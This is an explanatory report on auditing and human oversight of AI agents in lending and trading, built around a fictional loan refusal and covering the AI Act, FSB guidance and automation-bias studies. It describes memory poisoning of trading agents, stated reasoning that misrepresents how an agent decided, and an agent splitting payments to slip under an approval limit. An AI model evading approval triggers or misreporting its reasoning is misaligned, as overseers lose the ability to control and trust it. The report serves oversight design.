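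In lending, the most important link, between a finding and the statement line it came from, may be the hardest to record. The language model received all the statements at once, so the surrounding software can record which pages went in but not which line led the model to report a missed payment. The bank could require the model to cite a line, but the citation would be the model's own claim. Ren and colleagues would label each link as observed, declared or inferred, so that a reviewer could tell such a claim from an event the software recorded.

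### Recorded events and stated reasoning

A bank could draw two quite different diagrams of the same refusal. One would use the log and the other the agent's written explanation.

> **Recorded events:** bank statements → extracted facts → score of 560 → refusal → letter
>
> **Stated reasoning:** bank statements → second check of the payment → comparison with income and debts → doubts about repayment → score of 560 as confirmation → refusal

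The diagram of the agent's stated reasoning includes steps that are not in the log, so it makes the agent look more careful than the log does. Drawing the explanation as boxes and arrows adds no evidence. The diagram repeats any false statement in the explanation, and its arrows suggest that one step caused the next where the text may only have mentioned them in sequence.

The reasoning a model generates before it acts belongs in the log, because the model produced that text at that moment. A careful diagram would show it as generated text, separate from the tool calls, since it often doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision.

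Even a diagram of recorded events can make a step look more influential than it was, because an arrow shows only that the step fed into the next one. Testing whether the step changed the outcome requires running the decision again.

The result of rerunning an agent is hard to interpret. One study that Ren and colleagues cite reran agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times across three financial tasks. The leading models repeated their decisions 50 to 96% of the time. Small models were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20 to 42% accurate. If a rerun approves the fictional applicant, the cause could be chance, a new model version or a changed input. The auditor cannot tell which unless the original record specifies the model version and the input.

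### The gaps in trading research

Ren and colleagues checked whether studies of trading agents had recorded the five elements needed to reconstruct a decision: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, the link from order to intent, the model's version and configuration, and human intervention. No study had recorded more than three of them.

Alpha Arena, the contest in which models traded with real money, recorded inputs, reasoning and the link from each order to its justification. A design called Authority-Inference Separation keeps different records. Its agent can only propose a trade. Ordinary software checks the proposal against the firm's limits and approvals, then issues a single-use token for that exact trade. An auditor can see who authorised the trade and under which version of the firm's policy, but not how the agent came to propose it.

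Reasoning text and time-stamped inputs were the most common signals. Records of human intervention, external records, replays and links from orders to intent each appeared in only a few studies. Researchers have mostly preserved what is easiest to capture, including the agent's own account of its reasoning, which ranks lowest as evidence.

The finding is provisional. One person did the coding, often from summaries instead of full papers. The five elements also differ from the survey's own test of reconstruction, which covers tool calls and outputs but not reasoning. Research prototypes are not audited, so the logs inside trading firms may be better than the published ones. Still, this literature contains no complete record for firms to copy, and no supervisory text in the survey prescribes a format for one.

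### Locating the faulty step

Even a complete log does not guarantee that anyone will find the error. On Who&When, the 2025 benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, the best method reported by Ren and colleagues identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Models have improved considerably since 2025, so newer systems may do better, but they cannot recover information that a log omits. TelemetrySuffBench, a 2026 benchmark, found that records in today's usual formats are much better for detecting a failure than for locating its origin.

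A trading desk made up of several agents is much harder to review than the fictional loan, which had one agent, six events and an original document to check. One agent may read a false headline and another may place the order, and a transcript of their debate shows only what each agent wrote.

The cause may also lie in an earlier session. In an experiment called TradeTrap, researchers planted false information in an agent's memory, and it persisted from one session to the next. A log that began with the latest trade would record the agent using that information but not how the information entered its memory.

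Some failures never prompt a review. In another experiment, attackers changed the decisions of trading agents, yet the median loss from a successful attack was zero. A firm that investigated only its losing trades would have missed many of the compromised decisions.

### Whether a diagram helps a reviewer

A graph could make some errors easier to notice. If the missed payment had no link to a line in the bank statement, the gap would stand out more there than in several pages of log entries. But a tidy diagram may also make a reviewer too confident, particularly if it shows the agent's stated reasoning.

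In the credit survey by Martens and colleagues, narratives did better than SHAP charts. This finding does not establish whether a bank should show its reviewers a reasoning path, because the charts showed the weight of each factor rather than a sequence of steps, and the questions did not test whether participants could spot a wrong decision.

A bank could test this on its own staff. It would take a set of past applications, plant errors such as the misread debit in some of them, and give one group of reviewers a plain log and another a graph. It would then compare how many errors each group caught, how many false alarms it raised and how long it took. A third group, given a diagram of the agent's stated reasoning, would show whether a persuasive but unreliable picture makes reviewers worse. Ren and colleagues suggest a similar standard for a review tool they propose, which should help people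 reach correct conclusions faster without simply deferring to its summaries. They have not yet tested the tool.

### Privacy, trade secrets and volume

The record that would expose the misread debit contains six months of the applicant's bank statements. These might reveal medical bills, union fees or donations to a church, none of which the bank needs in order to explain the refusal. The GDPR forbids firms to keep personal data for longer than they need it. The draft standards that VDE summarised would similarly require firms to store long term only the logs that they need for legal or regulatory purposes, and to control who can read, change or delete them.

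A bank can reduce the conflict by keeping the statements in the loan file and storing only a reference and a digital fingerprint in the agent's log. The fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, would reveal any later change to the statements. But the bank cannot recover deleted statements from the fingerprint, so it would have to keep them for as long as it might need to defend the decision. A compromise that requires keeping less data is to preserve only the lines behind each adverse fact. This would have kept the debit of 3 March but might have lost the more important line, the reversal two days later.

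Trade secrets are mainly a problem between the bank and its vendor, because a full record includes prompts and settings that the vendor may want to protect. The applicant does not need to see these details, but the bank's validators and auditors do, so the bank should secure their access in its contract with the vendor.

Large volumes of logs are harder to review than to store. If a bank receives 50,000 loan applications a year and each produces a two-megabyte log, a year's logs would fit on an ordinary laptop. But reading them at five minutes each would take more than 4,000 hours, or the work of two or three full-time employees.

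Ren and colleagues propose that a second AI agent should do the first reading of the records. Ordinary software would keep the records, rerun decisions and reconcile accounts. The auditing agent could read the results but not change them. It would use a different family of model from the agent under review, so that the two are less likely to share blind spots. It would cite a record for every finding, and a person would sign off on its conclusions.

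Another simulation in the survey suggests that such an agent should have a small role. Language models that monitored simulated trading relied partly on names that revealed each trader's role. When researchers removed the names, the monitors' scores on a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms fell by 8 to 18 points, and a simple conventional detector outperformed them. At the fictional bank, an ordinary database search for recorded missed payments with a matching reversal would find every other applicant the agent had wronged in the same way.

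## What makes human review of a decision meaningful

No employee at the fictional bank saw the refusal before the letter went out. The bank could have required a loan officer to approve every refusal, and many laws rely on human review to catch a system's mistakes. Whether a review would have helped this applicant depends on what the officer could see and do, and on how people respond to a system's recommendation.

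### What Article 14 requires of the system

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the amended text, lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

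- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, for example with a stop button.

The provision on automation bias offers limited protection because it concerns only awareness, and an officer can know about the bias and still give in to it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes two forms of the bias. People may fail to act because the system raised no alert, or they may follow its advice despite evidence that the advice is wrong. An officer who upheld the fictional refusal with the bank statement open on the screen would make the second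 error.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of the Act's explicit reference to automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling reviewers to be aware of this bias, but the deployer controls much of what causes it, such as a reviewer's workload and targets.

An officer can override a refusal by approving the loan despite the score of 560, or by deleting the false entry and having the agent recalculate the score. Only deleting the entry would stop it from counting against the applicant's next application. If the review screen offered only "confirm" and "approve anyway", the officer could override the refusal but couldn't correct the record.

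Article 14 does not require a person to approve every loan refusal. It requires separate verification by two people only for remote biometric identification, and even there it allows exceptions. A bank might therefore comply by having staff monitor the agent and examine some of its decisions, if that is proportionate to the risk. Nobody approved the fictional bank's letter, but that does not necessarily mean the bank breached Article 14.

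The Act does not define "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to set clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective, or whether overseers recognise automation bias and understand a system well enough. Experience with the GDPR helps little, because its requirements for human involvement have also been hard to test. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a guideline on Article 14, but the European standard on human oversight is still a draft.

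### What the bank must add

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the July 2026 amendments left this wording unchanged.

"Support" could reasonably include enough time for review, since an officer without time to open a file cannot use the authority to overrule the decision. The Act does not explicitly require this, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. A vendor could therefore supply an excellent review screen to a bank that expects each officer to clear 160 cases a day.

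Banks can meet their monitoring duty under the AI Act by following financial governance rules, but this provision does not cover the choice and training of overseers (AI Act Service Desk).

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. Most private firms are exempt unless they provide public services, but the duty expressly covers anyone who deploys a system for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, which gives the text as it stood before the July amendments, the assessment must describe:

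- how, for how long and how often the firm will use the system;
- which groups of people it may affect and what specific harm it could do them;
- how the firm will implement human oversight;
- what the firm will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

The firm must send the results to the supervising authority and update them if circumstances change. It can reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the provider. These rules require a bank to describe its oversight arrangements in writing, but not to prove that they work. For example, a bank could meet the requirement to describe its oversight by writing that a trained loan officer reviews each refusal, even if the officer never opens a bank statement.

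### Tests of meaningful involvement

Data protection authorities assess human review to decide whether the rules on solely automated decisions apply. Green reports that the European guidelines say reviewers should have authority and competence and consider all the relevant data, and warn that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office gave the same warning in its 2020 guidance.

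To counter automation bias, the Financial Stability Board suggests that firms measure reviewers' performance in ways that reward good oversight decisions. Firms should also record when reviewers override the system, analyse the pattern and assess whether the oversight is effective. The Board would investigate reviewers who always approve an agent's recommendations and those who override them so often that the agent seems to be at fault.

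| | EU data protection guidelines | AI Act | Financial Stability Board | California's privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Guidance | Binding from December 2027 | Voluntary | Binding |
| Authority to change the outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Competence or understanding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to consider other information | Yes | Not expressly | Not expressly | Yes |
| Incentive to intervene | No | No | Yes | No |
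| Attention to how often reviewers disagree | Yes | No | Yes | No |

None of these texts sets a minimum time for a review, and neither does the UK's statutory test of "meaningful human involvement".

### Three minutes with the fictional refusal

Suppose the bank now sends each refusal to an experienced loan officer, who has three minutes to review it and the authority to overturn it. The officer's screen shows the score of 560, the pass mark of 620 and the agent's explanation, including its claim to have "double-checked" the missed payment. The screen also has a link to six months of bank statements.

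The officer has the authority and, in lending, the competence. But if the statements contain 300 entries, three minutes allows 0.6 seconds for each, even if the officer skips the agent's explanation. In practice, the officer will read the explanation, see three ordinary reasons for refusal and confirm the refusal. This review would fail the European guidelines' requirement to consider all the relevant data, though the bank's records would show that a qualified person with full access to the file had approved the decision.

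Han argues that approval becomes "performative" when a reviewer can neither follow an agent's reasoning nor reproduce its decision. That describes this officer well, though the remedy here is much simpler than reproducing the whole decision. The officer needs to see something like this:

Suppose an application fails because an agent recorded a missed payment on 3 March. The reviewer is told that without this entry, the score would be 640 and the application would pass. The reviewer also sees that a direct debit of 120.00 was made on 3 March and reversed on 5 March, and that the agent sometimes records reversed debits as missed payments. With this information, the reviewer can check whether the entry is a mistake and whether the decision should change.

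Based on the counterfactual score, this entry deserves more of the officer's attention than the short account history. The second statement line matters most because without it the screen would show only the debit of 3 March, which would appear to support the agent's finding. Checking the entry might then make the officer more confident in it, even though it is false.

Even then, the officer may need to know why the bank reversed the debit. A reversal for lack of funds could well mean that the applicant missed a payment, whereas the reversal of a mistaken charge would not. The officer might find the reason in the bank's payment records, or might have to call the applicant, which would take more than three minutes. The officer therefore needs a third option, to hold the decision until someone has checked.

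Designers of lending systems do not always test whether reviewers can use the evidence they receive. In Tiwari's CredWise prototype, the model flags anyone whose estimated chance of default is at least 23%, and a human reviewer makes the final decision. The published test results imply that about three-quarters of the flagged borrowers repaid, but none of Tiwari's seven research questions covers whether a reviewer can tell these borrowers from those who defaulted.

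### Predicting defaults with a model's advice

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports an experiment on how well people use such advice. Green and Chen recruited 732 members of the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant read short profiles of 40 real Lending Club borrowers and estimated how likely each borrower was to default. All but one group received advice from a machine-learning model with an AUC of 0.71.

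For each estimate, participants received a score of

1 − (prediction − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. Someone who gave a 30% risk to a borrower who repaid would score 0.91. Participants earned $2 plus a bonus of up to $2 that depended on these scores, so they had a reason to be accurate.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| No advice | 0.757 |
| Model's prediction, then the true outcome after each case | 0.779 |
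| Model's prediction | 0.802 |
| Own estimate first, then the model's prediction and a second estimate | 0.813 |
| Model alone | 0.823 |

Advice made people more accurate, but even the best group did worse than the model alone. One further group saw an explanation of which factors had raised or lowered the predicted risk, and another found the model's prediction already filled in on the form. Neither differed significantly from the group that saw only the prediction.

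Participants were also poor judges of both their own accuracy and the model's. Their confidence did not reliably increase with their accuracy in any group, and in two groups the more confident participants were less accurate. Only the group with explanations relied on the model more when its predictions were better. In a parallel experiment on releasing defendants before trial, with 1,156 participants, the group with explanations relied on the model more when its predictions were worse.

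These results apply to only part of the loan officer's job. The participants were not lenders, had no documents to check, and were predicting an uncertain future event. The fictional officer has to establish whether something happened in March, and there is evidence to check.

### Professionals with biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources, for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). Each participant made 12 choices, each between two applicants.

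The applicants were 528 members of the public who had taken part in an earlier stage. For the lending task, each had received 100 units of experimental money, which an investment turned into 300, and had decided how much to return to the lender. The bankers' pay depended on how much one of their chosen applicants had returned, and the recruiters' pay on how many sums a chosen applicant had completed correctly.

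One group decided without AI. A second group received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. A third received advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how the model graded each characteristic. In the published example, a man receives two plus signs for his gender and a woman receives two minus signs.

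The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the bias against men but not the nationality bias. With the generic model, their decisions disadvantaged women and Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the professionals were averse to the algorithm and did not show automation bias. Even when the model graded one applicant two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. These findings are compatible, because advice that changes only a few decisions can still skew the overall result if it always changes them in the same direction. A bank that looked only for reviewers who approve everything would miss this effect.

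The payments may also have encouraged participants to accept discriminatory advice. The generic lending model was right 91.7% of the time and the fair one 84.5%, and most participants would have earned more by following either model than they did by deciding for themselves. In interviews afterwards, 13 volunteers said their role was to represent their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether its recommendations had been right.

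The Commission concludes in its own summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports this for choices between people described by six characteristics, but it does not show how often a banker would catch a factual error in a loan file.

### Evidence from real decisions

Neither experiment involved loan officers deciding real applications, where a mistake could harm a customer or the officer's career. Evidence from real decisions is available from US courts, where judges have for years received scores that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, finds that these scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

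Green and Chen report that judges in Kentucky and Virginia frequently overrode algorithmic recommendations to release defendants and relied on the risk scores less over time. By contrast, Green cites a finding that London police using live facial recognition judged the system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

One possible reason for the difference is that people are more likely to be blamed for one kind of mistake than the other. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime may face public criticism, while few people notice an unnecessary detention. Loan officers have similar incentives. If an officer overrules a refusal and the borrower defaults, the bank records a loss and the officer's name is on the file, but if the officer upholds a wrongful refusal, the bank may never find out. Officers therefore have good reason to overrule approvals and leave refusals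 alone, which would not help the fictional applicant.

The most encouraging example comes from child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied their decisions when the scores were wrong, and Green reports that the staff overrode many of the errors. They probably did better because they had other information about the families to compare with the score. If so, this supports giving the loan officer the statement lines, since the agent's account gives the officer nothing independent to compare it with.

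### Whether explanations help reviewers

The research that Green reviews mostly suggests that seeing a model's reasons does not help reviewers find more mistakes, although Article 14 treats interpretation tools as an aid to oversight. In several studies, explanations did not help people make better use of a model's predictions. In some, explanations made people trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong or the explanations had nothing to do with how the model worked. In another study, people who could see a model's workings were worse at detecting and correcting its errors.

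These studies date from 2019 to 2021 and did not test the fluent narratives that language models now write, so they do not show whether such narratives increase or reduce over-reliance. An increase is a concern because language models can turn a favourable fact into a plausible reason for refusal, which is the sort of error a hurried reviewer would accept.

Automation bias also makes the results that firms report from live systems harder to interpret. At OCBC, analysts confirmed a larger share of alerts after the bank introduced its new detection model along with generated narratives. The model may explain the increase, but persuasive narratives could also have led analysts to confirm alerts they should have dismissed. To separate these explanations, the bank would need other analysts to judge a sample of the same accounts without the narratives.

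The content of an explanation may matter more than whether there is one. A list of factors shows the reviewer why the model predicted a 94% probability of default, but the reviewer can seldom check whether that figure is right. A link to two lines of a bank statement, however, lets the reviewer check a fact. The studies Green reviews mainly concern explanations of predictions, so they are weaker evidence against showing reviewers source documents.

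### The case against relying on reviewers

Green argues from this research that people cannot reliably provide any of the forms of human oversight that policies on government algorithms call for. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Some restrict decisions taken solely by a machine, and some emphasise the official's discretion. Others demand "meaningful" oversight, but none of these defines it.

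Part of his argument rests on an old problem with automation. An organisation adopts a model because it predicts better than its staff do, then asks the same staff to identify the model's bad predictions, which is harder than making the predictions. Rules against solely automated decisions may make matters worse by encouraging organisations to add a token reviewer.

Green also argues that ineffective oversight does harm by making a flawed system seem safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, if they used their own discretion and received a written warning about its limitations. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score is useful only if it is allowed to change decisions, in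 which case it needs to be sound. He argues that if the court doubted the score's accuracy, it should have examined the score more closely instead of leaving the problem to judges.

Human oversight also provides someone to blame when a system makes a mistake. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false match from a facial recognition system. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief cited "a horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, neither of whom had chosen the technology.

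The fictional loan officer could easily end up in the same position. If the applicant complained, the bank could point to the officer's approval and the link to the statements. But the bank chose the agent, designed the screen and set the three-minute limit.

The argument is strongest where reviewers must second-guess predictions, as in most of the experiments, and weaker for errors of fact. The officer can see that the bank reversed a debit without being better than the model at predicting default. The AI Act also addresses part of the complaint about blame, because Articles 14 and 26 place duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the individual reviewer. A bank could still discipline the officer, but it could not use the officer's approval to escape its own duty to provide training, authority and support.

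### Replies and how far researchers have tested them

Green accepts that better design could improve oversight, but calls it an open empirical question by how much. Researchers have tested some of the proposed remedies and barely studied others.

The best-tested change is to ask reviewers for their own judgment before they see the system's. In Green and Chen's loan experiment, this raised the average score from 0.802 to 0.813. People also seemed to learn from it, since even their first estimates scored 0.799, better than those of the group without advice. In the experiment on defendants, it produced the smallest racial disparities of any group with advice. The gains were small and the participants were laypeople, but the results went in the same direction in both experiments.

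A loan officer could similarly look for missed payments in the statements before seeing the agent's findings. Doing this for every application would use up most of the time the agent saves, so the bank could limit it to cases where a single entry decides the outcome, such as the fictional refusal.

**Training and feedback.** Training can reduce some aspects of automation bias but, according to the research Green cites, does not eliminate it. Unexpectedly, participants who received feedback on the true outcome after each loan were less accurate than those who saw only the model's prediction. Many seem to have responded to the yes-or-no outcomes by making more extreme predictions. This result may not extend to feedback on facts. For example, an officer who learns that a recorded missed payment was a reversed debit can check for reversals in the next file.

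Some US agencies require staff to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. Green lists this among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. The requirement could discourage careless overrides, but it also makes it easier to agree with the system than to override it. A bank that wants officers to disagree when necessary could also ask them to justify a sample of their confirmations.

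An officer who spends three minutes on each case reviews about 160 refusals in an eight-hour day. If the agent makes a serious mistake in one refusal out of every hundred, the officer will see one or two a day and may stop expecting them. The bank could add fictional files with known errors to keep officers alert and measure how many errors they catch. If one file in every 50 contained a planted error, an officer would see about 100 of these errors in six weeks, enough to estimate the proportion caught to within about ten percentage points.

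Neither Green and Chen nor Gaudeul and colleagues tested this remedy. It would need safeguards so that a planted file never leads to a letter to a real customer. Officers might also learn to recognise the planted files.

The Financial Stability Board's advice to track overrides takes little effort to follow, but an override rate is easy to misread because it doesn't show whether the reviewer overturned the right decisions. Suppose 100 of 10,000 refusals are wrong. An officer who overturns exactly those 100 has an override rate of 1%, but so does an officer who overturns 100 refusals at random, of which only about one will be wrong. An officer who confirms every refusal agrees with the agent 100% of the time, barely more than the perfect reviewer's 99%.

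When an agent is accurate, a reviewer's frequent agreement with it is weak evidence that the reviewer isn't checking its decisions. The bank would learn more by giving a second officer ample time to examine a random sample of both confirmed and overturned refusals.

Participants in both the American and the European experiments could earn more by making better choices, but they were still not good judges of the advice they received. Neither study compared different rewards or time limits, so neither measured how much those matter. The studies also did not reproduce the incentives of a loan officer, for whom an approval that goes wrong is more visible than a wrongful refusal. A bank could partly correct this imbalance by crediting officers for each wrongful refusal they find and by not counting held cases against their daily targets.

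Green instead proposes moving the burden of proof from the reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify the choice in a written report, with evidence that people can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the report. Public approval would be awkward to require of a private bank, but the evidence requirement would fit easily into the assessment under Article 27.

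A bank could meet that demand by testing its own officers with its own screens and time limits. If the officers found only three of 20 planted reversals, the bank could not honestly describe their review as a safeguard against that error. It would have to give them more time, show them the relevant statement lines, or add a software check for reversed debits that does not depend on the officers.

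## Continuous oversight of agents in operation

By planting errors, a bank can measure how well its loan officers judge the refusals they see. But a busy agent makes far more decisions than officers can review, and its performance can change overnight if the vendor updates the language model. Lawmakers and supervisors therefore expect firms to keep overseeing an agent for as long as they use it. People often call this "continuous" oversight, which can mean at least four things:

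- a person watches the agent whenever it is working;
- software monitors the agent whenever it is working, and a person responds to alerts;
- the agent works alone but must stop at set points for a person's approval;
- people review the agent's performance at intervals for as long as the firm uses it.

The fictional lending agent took 29 seconds from receiving the application to sending the letter. A person monitoring it would have had to check six months of bank statements in that time. Software could have matched the debit of 3 March with its reversal almost instantly and alerted someone. If the letter had required an officer's approval, the officer could have taken as long as needed to review the refusal. A quarterly review would have come too late to prevent the refusal, but it might have shown that the agent often misread reversed debits. The bank could then have looked for other applicants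 the agent had wronged.

### What the AI Act requires during use

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, people must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively "during the period in which they are in use". This wording does not require anyone to watch them constantly. A bank could comply with automatic alerts and an employee on call, if that is proportionate to the risk.

Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system's operation "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the provider can strongly influence what they monitor. If the instructions for the lending agent included a weekly comparison of recorded missed payments with later reversals, the bank would have to carry it out. The instructions can also specify approval points, which the Act otherwise leaves largely to firms. The bank would then have to follow them, because Article 26(1) requires deployers to use the system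 as instructed.

If a bank that deploys an agent has reason to believe that it may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, the bank must suspend the agent and inform the provider and the supervising authority without undue delay. It must also report serious incidents immediately, starting with the provider. One misread debit would probably not trigger either duty. The case would be harder to judge if the bank found that the agent misread the statements of one ethnic group more often than those of other groups, since non-discrimination is a fundamental right.

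The provision that lets banks rely on financial governance rules mentions only monitoring, so a bank would be unwise to assume that following those rules also fulfils its duties to suspend and report.

Article 72 requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, to evaluate its "continuous compliance" with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which matters for agents that delegate work to one another. A bank that provides its own credit agent may build this work into the monitoring it already does under financial law, if that gives equivalent protection.

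Article 72 uses "continuous" to describe the system's compliance, not the monitoring. Article 9 uses it for risk management, which it describes as a process of regular, systematic review. The Act's usage is therefore closest to periodic review over the system's life. Articles 14 and 26(5) are compatible with automatic monitoring with a human response, and none of these four articles requires a person to watch constantly.

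Article 26(5) applies from 2 December 2027. Article 72 is not in the sections that the July 2026 amendments postponed, so it may formally apply already. However, providers have little compliance to evaluate until the high-risk requirements start.

### The Financial Stability Board's draft

The Financial Stability Board's voluntary practices are more specific about agents than the AI Act is. The board published its draft on 10 June 2026 and invited comments until 22 July. Respondents include the American Bankers Association, the Association of German Banks and the AI Standards Lab (FSB, 2026).

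In the draft, the board's main concern about agents was their speed. It warned that an agent might depart from a firm's intentions before staff noticed or could intervene (The Star, *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, 2026).

Sound practice 10, on human oversight, recommends that firms match their oversight to the importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use. The draft listed six forms of oversight. Three were human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. The others were:

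- AI-in-the-loop, in which AI helps people to monitor a system, for example by sending them alerts;
- a kill switch, which lets people halt or restrict the system;
- contestability, which lets customers appeal against a decision.

A bank could use all six forms together for one lending agent. Contestability differs from the others because it relies on the customer to notice the problem.

The Financial Stability Board suggested further measures for agents. Firms could define actions that an agent must never take or may take only with approval, and restrict its contact with other agents and systems until they are confident that it is safe. They could require one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value, and have a person carry out payments instead of giving the agent direct access to the payment system. The board also advised firms to watch for agents using more tools or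 customer records than a task needs.

Firms would also decide in advance when to move from one form of oversight to another. The fictional bank might require an officer to approve every refusal during the agent's first month. If audits found few errors, it could require approval only for selected refusals, then return to full approval whenever the vendor changed the language model. This makes more sense than choosing one form of oversight at launch, because an agent that made few errors before an update may make more afterwards.

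The draft would also have firms assign monitoring to employees who did not design or develop the system. Developers may recognise a fault sooner, but they have more reason to explain it away.

### What changed in October

The board published the final version on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT, this version keeps the 12 practices, which remain voluntary, and adds material on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers.

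According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, the board now recommends clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval, and more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses. The board attributed the changes to comments it received, firms' growing interest in agents, and the particular risks and controls that agents involve.

The June draft already mentioned approval "at appropriate checkpoints". Firms should now also be able to state the conditions for approval and relate them to risk. An instruction to "escalate unusual cases" would hardly qualify, because it leaves the agent to decide what is unusual.

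The board dropped the comparison of agents to "synthetic employees", which had some practical value because both employees and agents need defined duties and limited access. But a manager can ask an employee why they broke a rule and expect them to remember the answer next month, and can't count on either with an agent. A software update can also change how an agent behaves, so its past record is a less reliable guide than an employee's. In the final text, the board instead warns that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways", which is a better reason for approval triggers than any resemblance to junior staff.

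*全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on an analysis by the law firm Skadden, describes further changes. The final text introduces the term "least agency", meaning that firms should give an agent only the authority and access it needs for its task. The draft already recommended "least privilege", a similar computer security principle about permissions. The new term seems to place more weight on what an agent may do on its own. Least privilege would let the lending agent open only this applicant's statements, while least agency might also require it to leave sending refusals to someone else.

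The draft suggested identifiers for individual agents, and the final version recommends unique identifiers that distinguish agents from human users. If an agent worked through a loan officer's account, the approval log could show that the officer approved a refusal they had never seen.

The final text lists only four forms of oversight, omitting the kill switch and contestability. Both are arguably mechanisms rather than forms of supervision, so the board may still recommend them.

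### Choosing approval triggers

An approval trigger helps only if it fires on decisions that are likely to be wrong. Several obvious triggers would have let the fictional refusal through without human approval.

| Trigger | Would it have held the fictional refusal? |
|---|---|
| The agent reports low confidence | Probably not, since it claimed to have double-checked the payment |
| The score is within 20 points of the pass mark | No, the score was 60 points short |
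| The loan exceeds a set amount | Only if the applicant wanted a large loan |
| One adverse entry decides the outcome | Yes, because the score would otherwise have been 640 |
| A recorded missed payment has a matching reversal | Yes |
| The agent proposes any refusal | Yes |

A trigger for borderline scores finds cases where the officer could reasonably disagree with the model's result. It is much less useful for catching false facts, because a serious one can push a good applicant well below the borderline range. The missed payment lowered this applicant's score by 80 points.

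The trigger for matching reversals is precise, but someone must already know that agents make this mistake. A trigger for any single decisive entry is broader and could catch errors nobody has thought of. To use it, the bank must rerun the scoring model without each adverse entry in turn, which takes little compute for a conventional model with few inputs.

Whether a payment needs human approval usually depends on its amount, and an agent could get around a limit on single payments without anyone intending it to. For example, an agent that needs approval for payments above €10,000 could pay a €12,000 invoice without approval by making two payments of €6,000. A limit on the total paid to each supplier over a week would be harder to avoid.

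Ordinary software outside the agent should apply the triggers, because the agent could misread a trigger's condition as easily as it misread the bank statement.

### An illustrative caseload

Suppose a large lender's agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person needs six minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 1,000 hours, or 125 people working eight-hour days. If triggers escalated 3% of the decisions, the 300 cases would take 30 hours to review, which four people could do in a day.

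Now suppose that 1% of the decisions are wrong, that the triggers flag 60% of the wrong ones, and that reviewers recognise 70% of the errors they see. The number of errors caught is

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42.

The other 58 errors take effect. Reviewers saw 18 of them and missed the problem, while the other 40 never reached a reviewer.

| Method | Decisions reviewed | Hours a day | Errors caught out of 100 |
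|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 10,000 | 1,000 | 70 |
| Random 3% sample | 300 | 30 | About 2 |
| Triggers that escalate 3% | 300 | 30 | 42 |

These inputs are invented, but they show why triggers are attractive. With triggers, each error caught takes about 43 minutes of staff time. Full review would catch 28 more errors but take 970 more hours, or nearly 35 hours for each additional error. It may catch fewer than that in practice, because reviewers would find only one error in every 100 files instead of one in five, and people who rarely find anything may stop looking carefully.

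In this calculation, even if better training enabled reviewers to recognise every error they saw, they would catch only 60. If the triggers flagged 80% of errors within the same 300 cases, reviewers would catch 56 instead of 42 without getting any better at recognising them.

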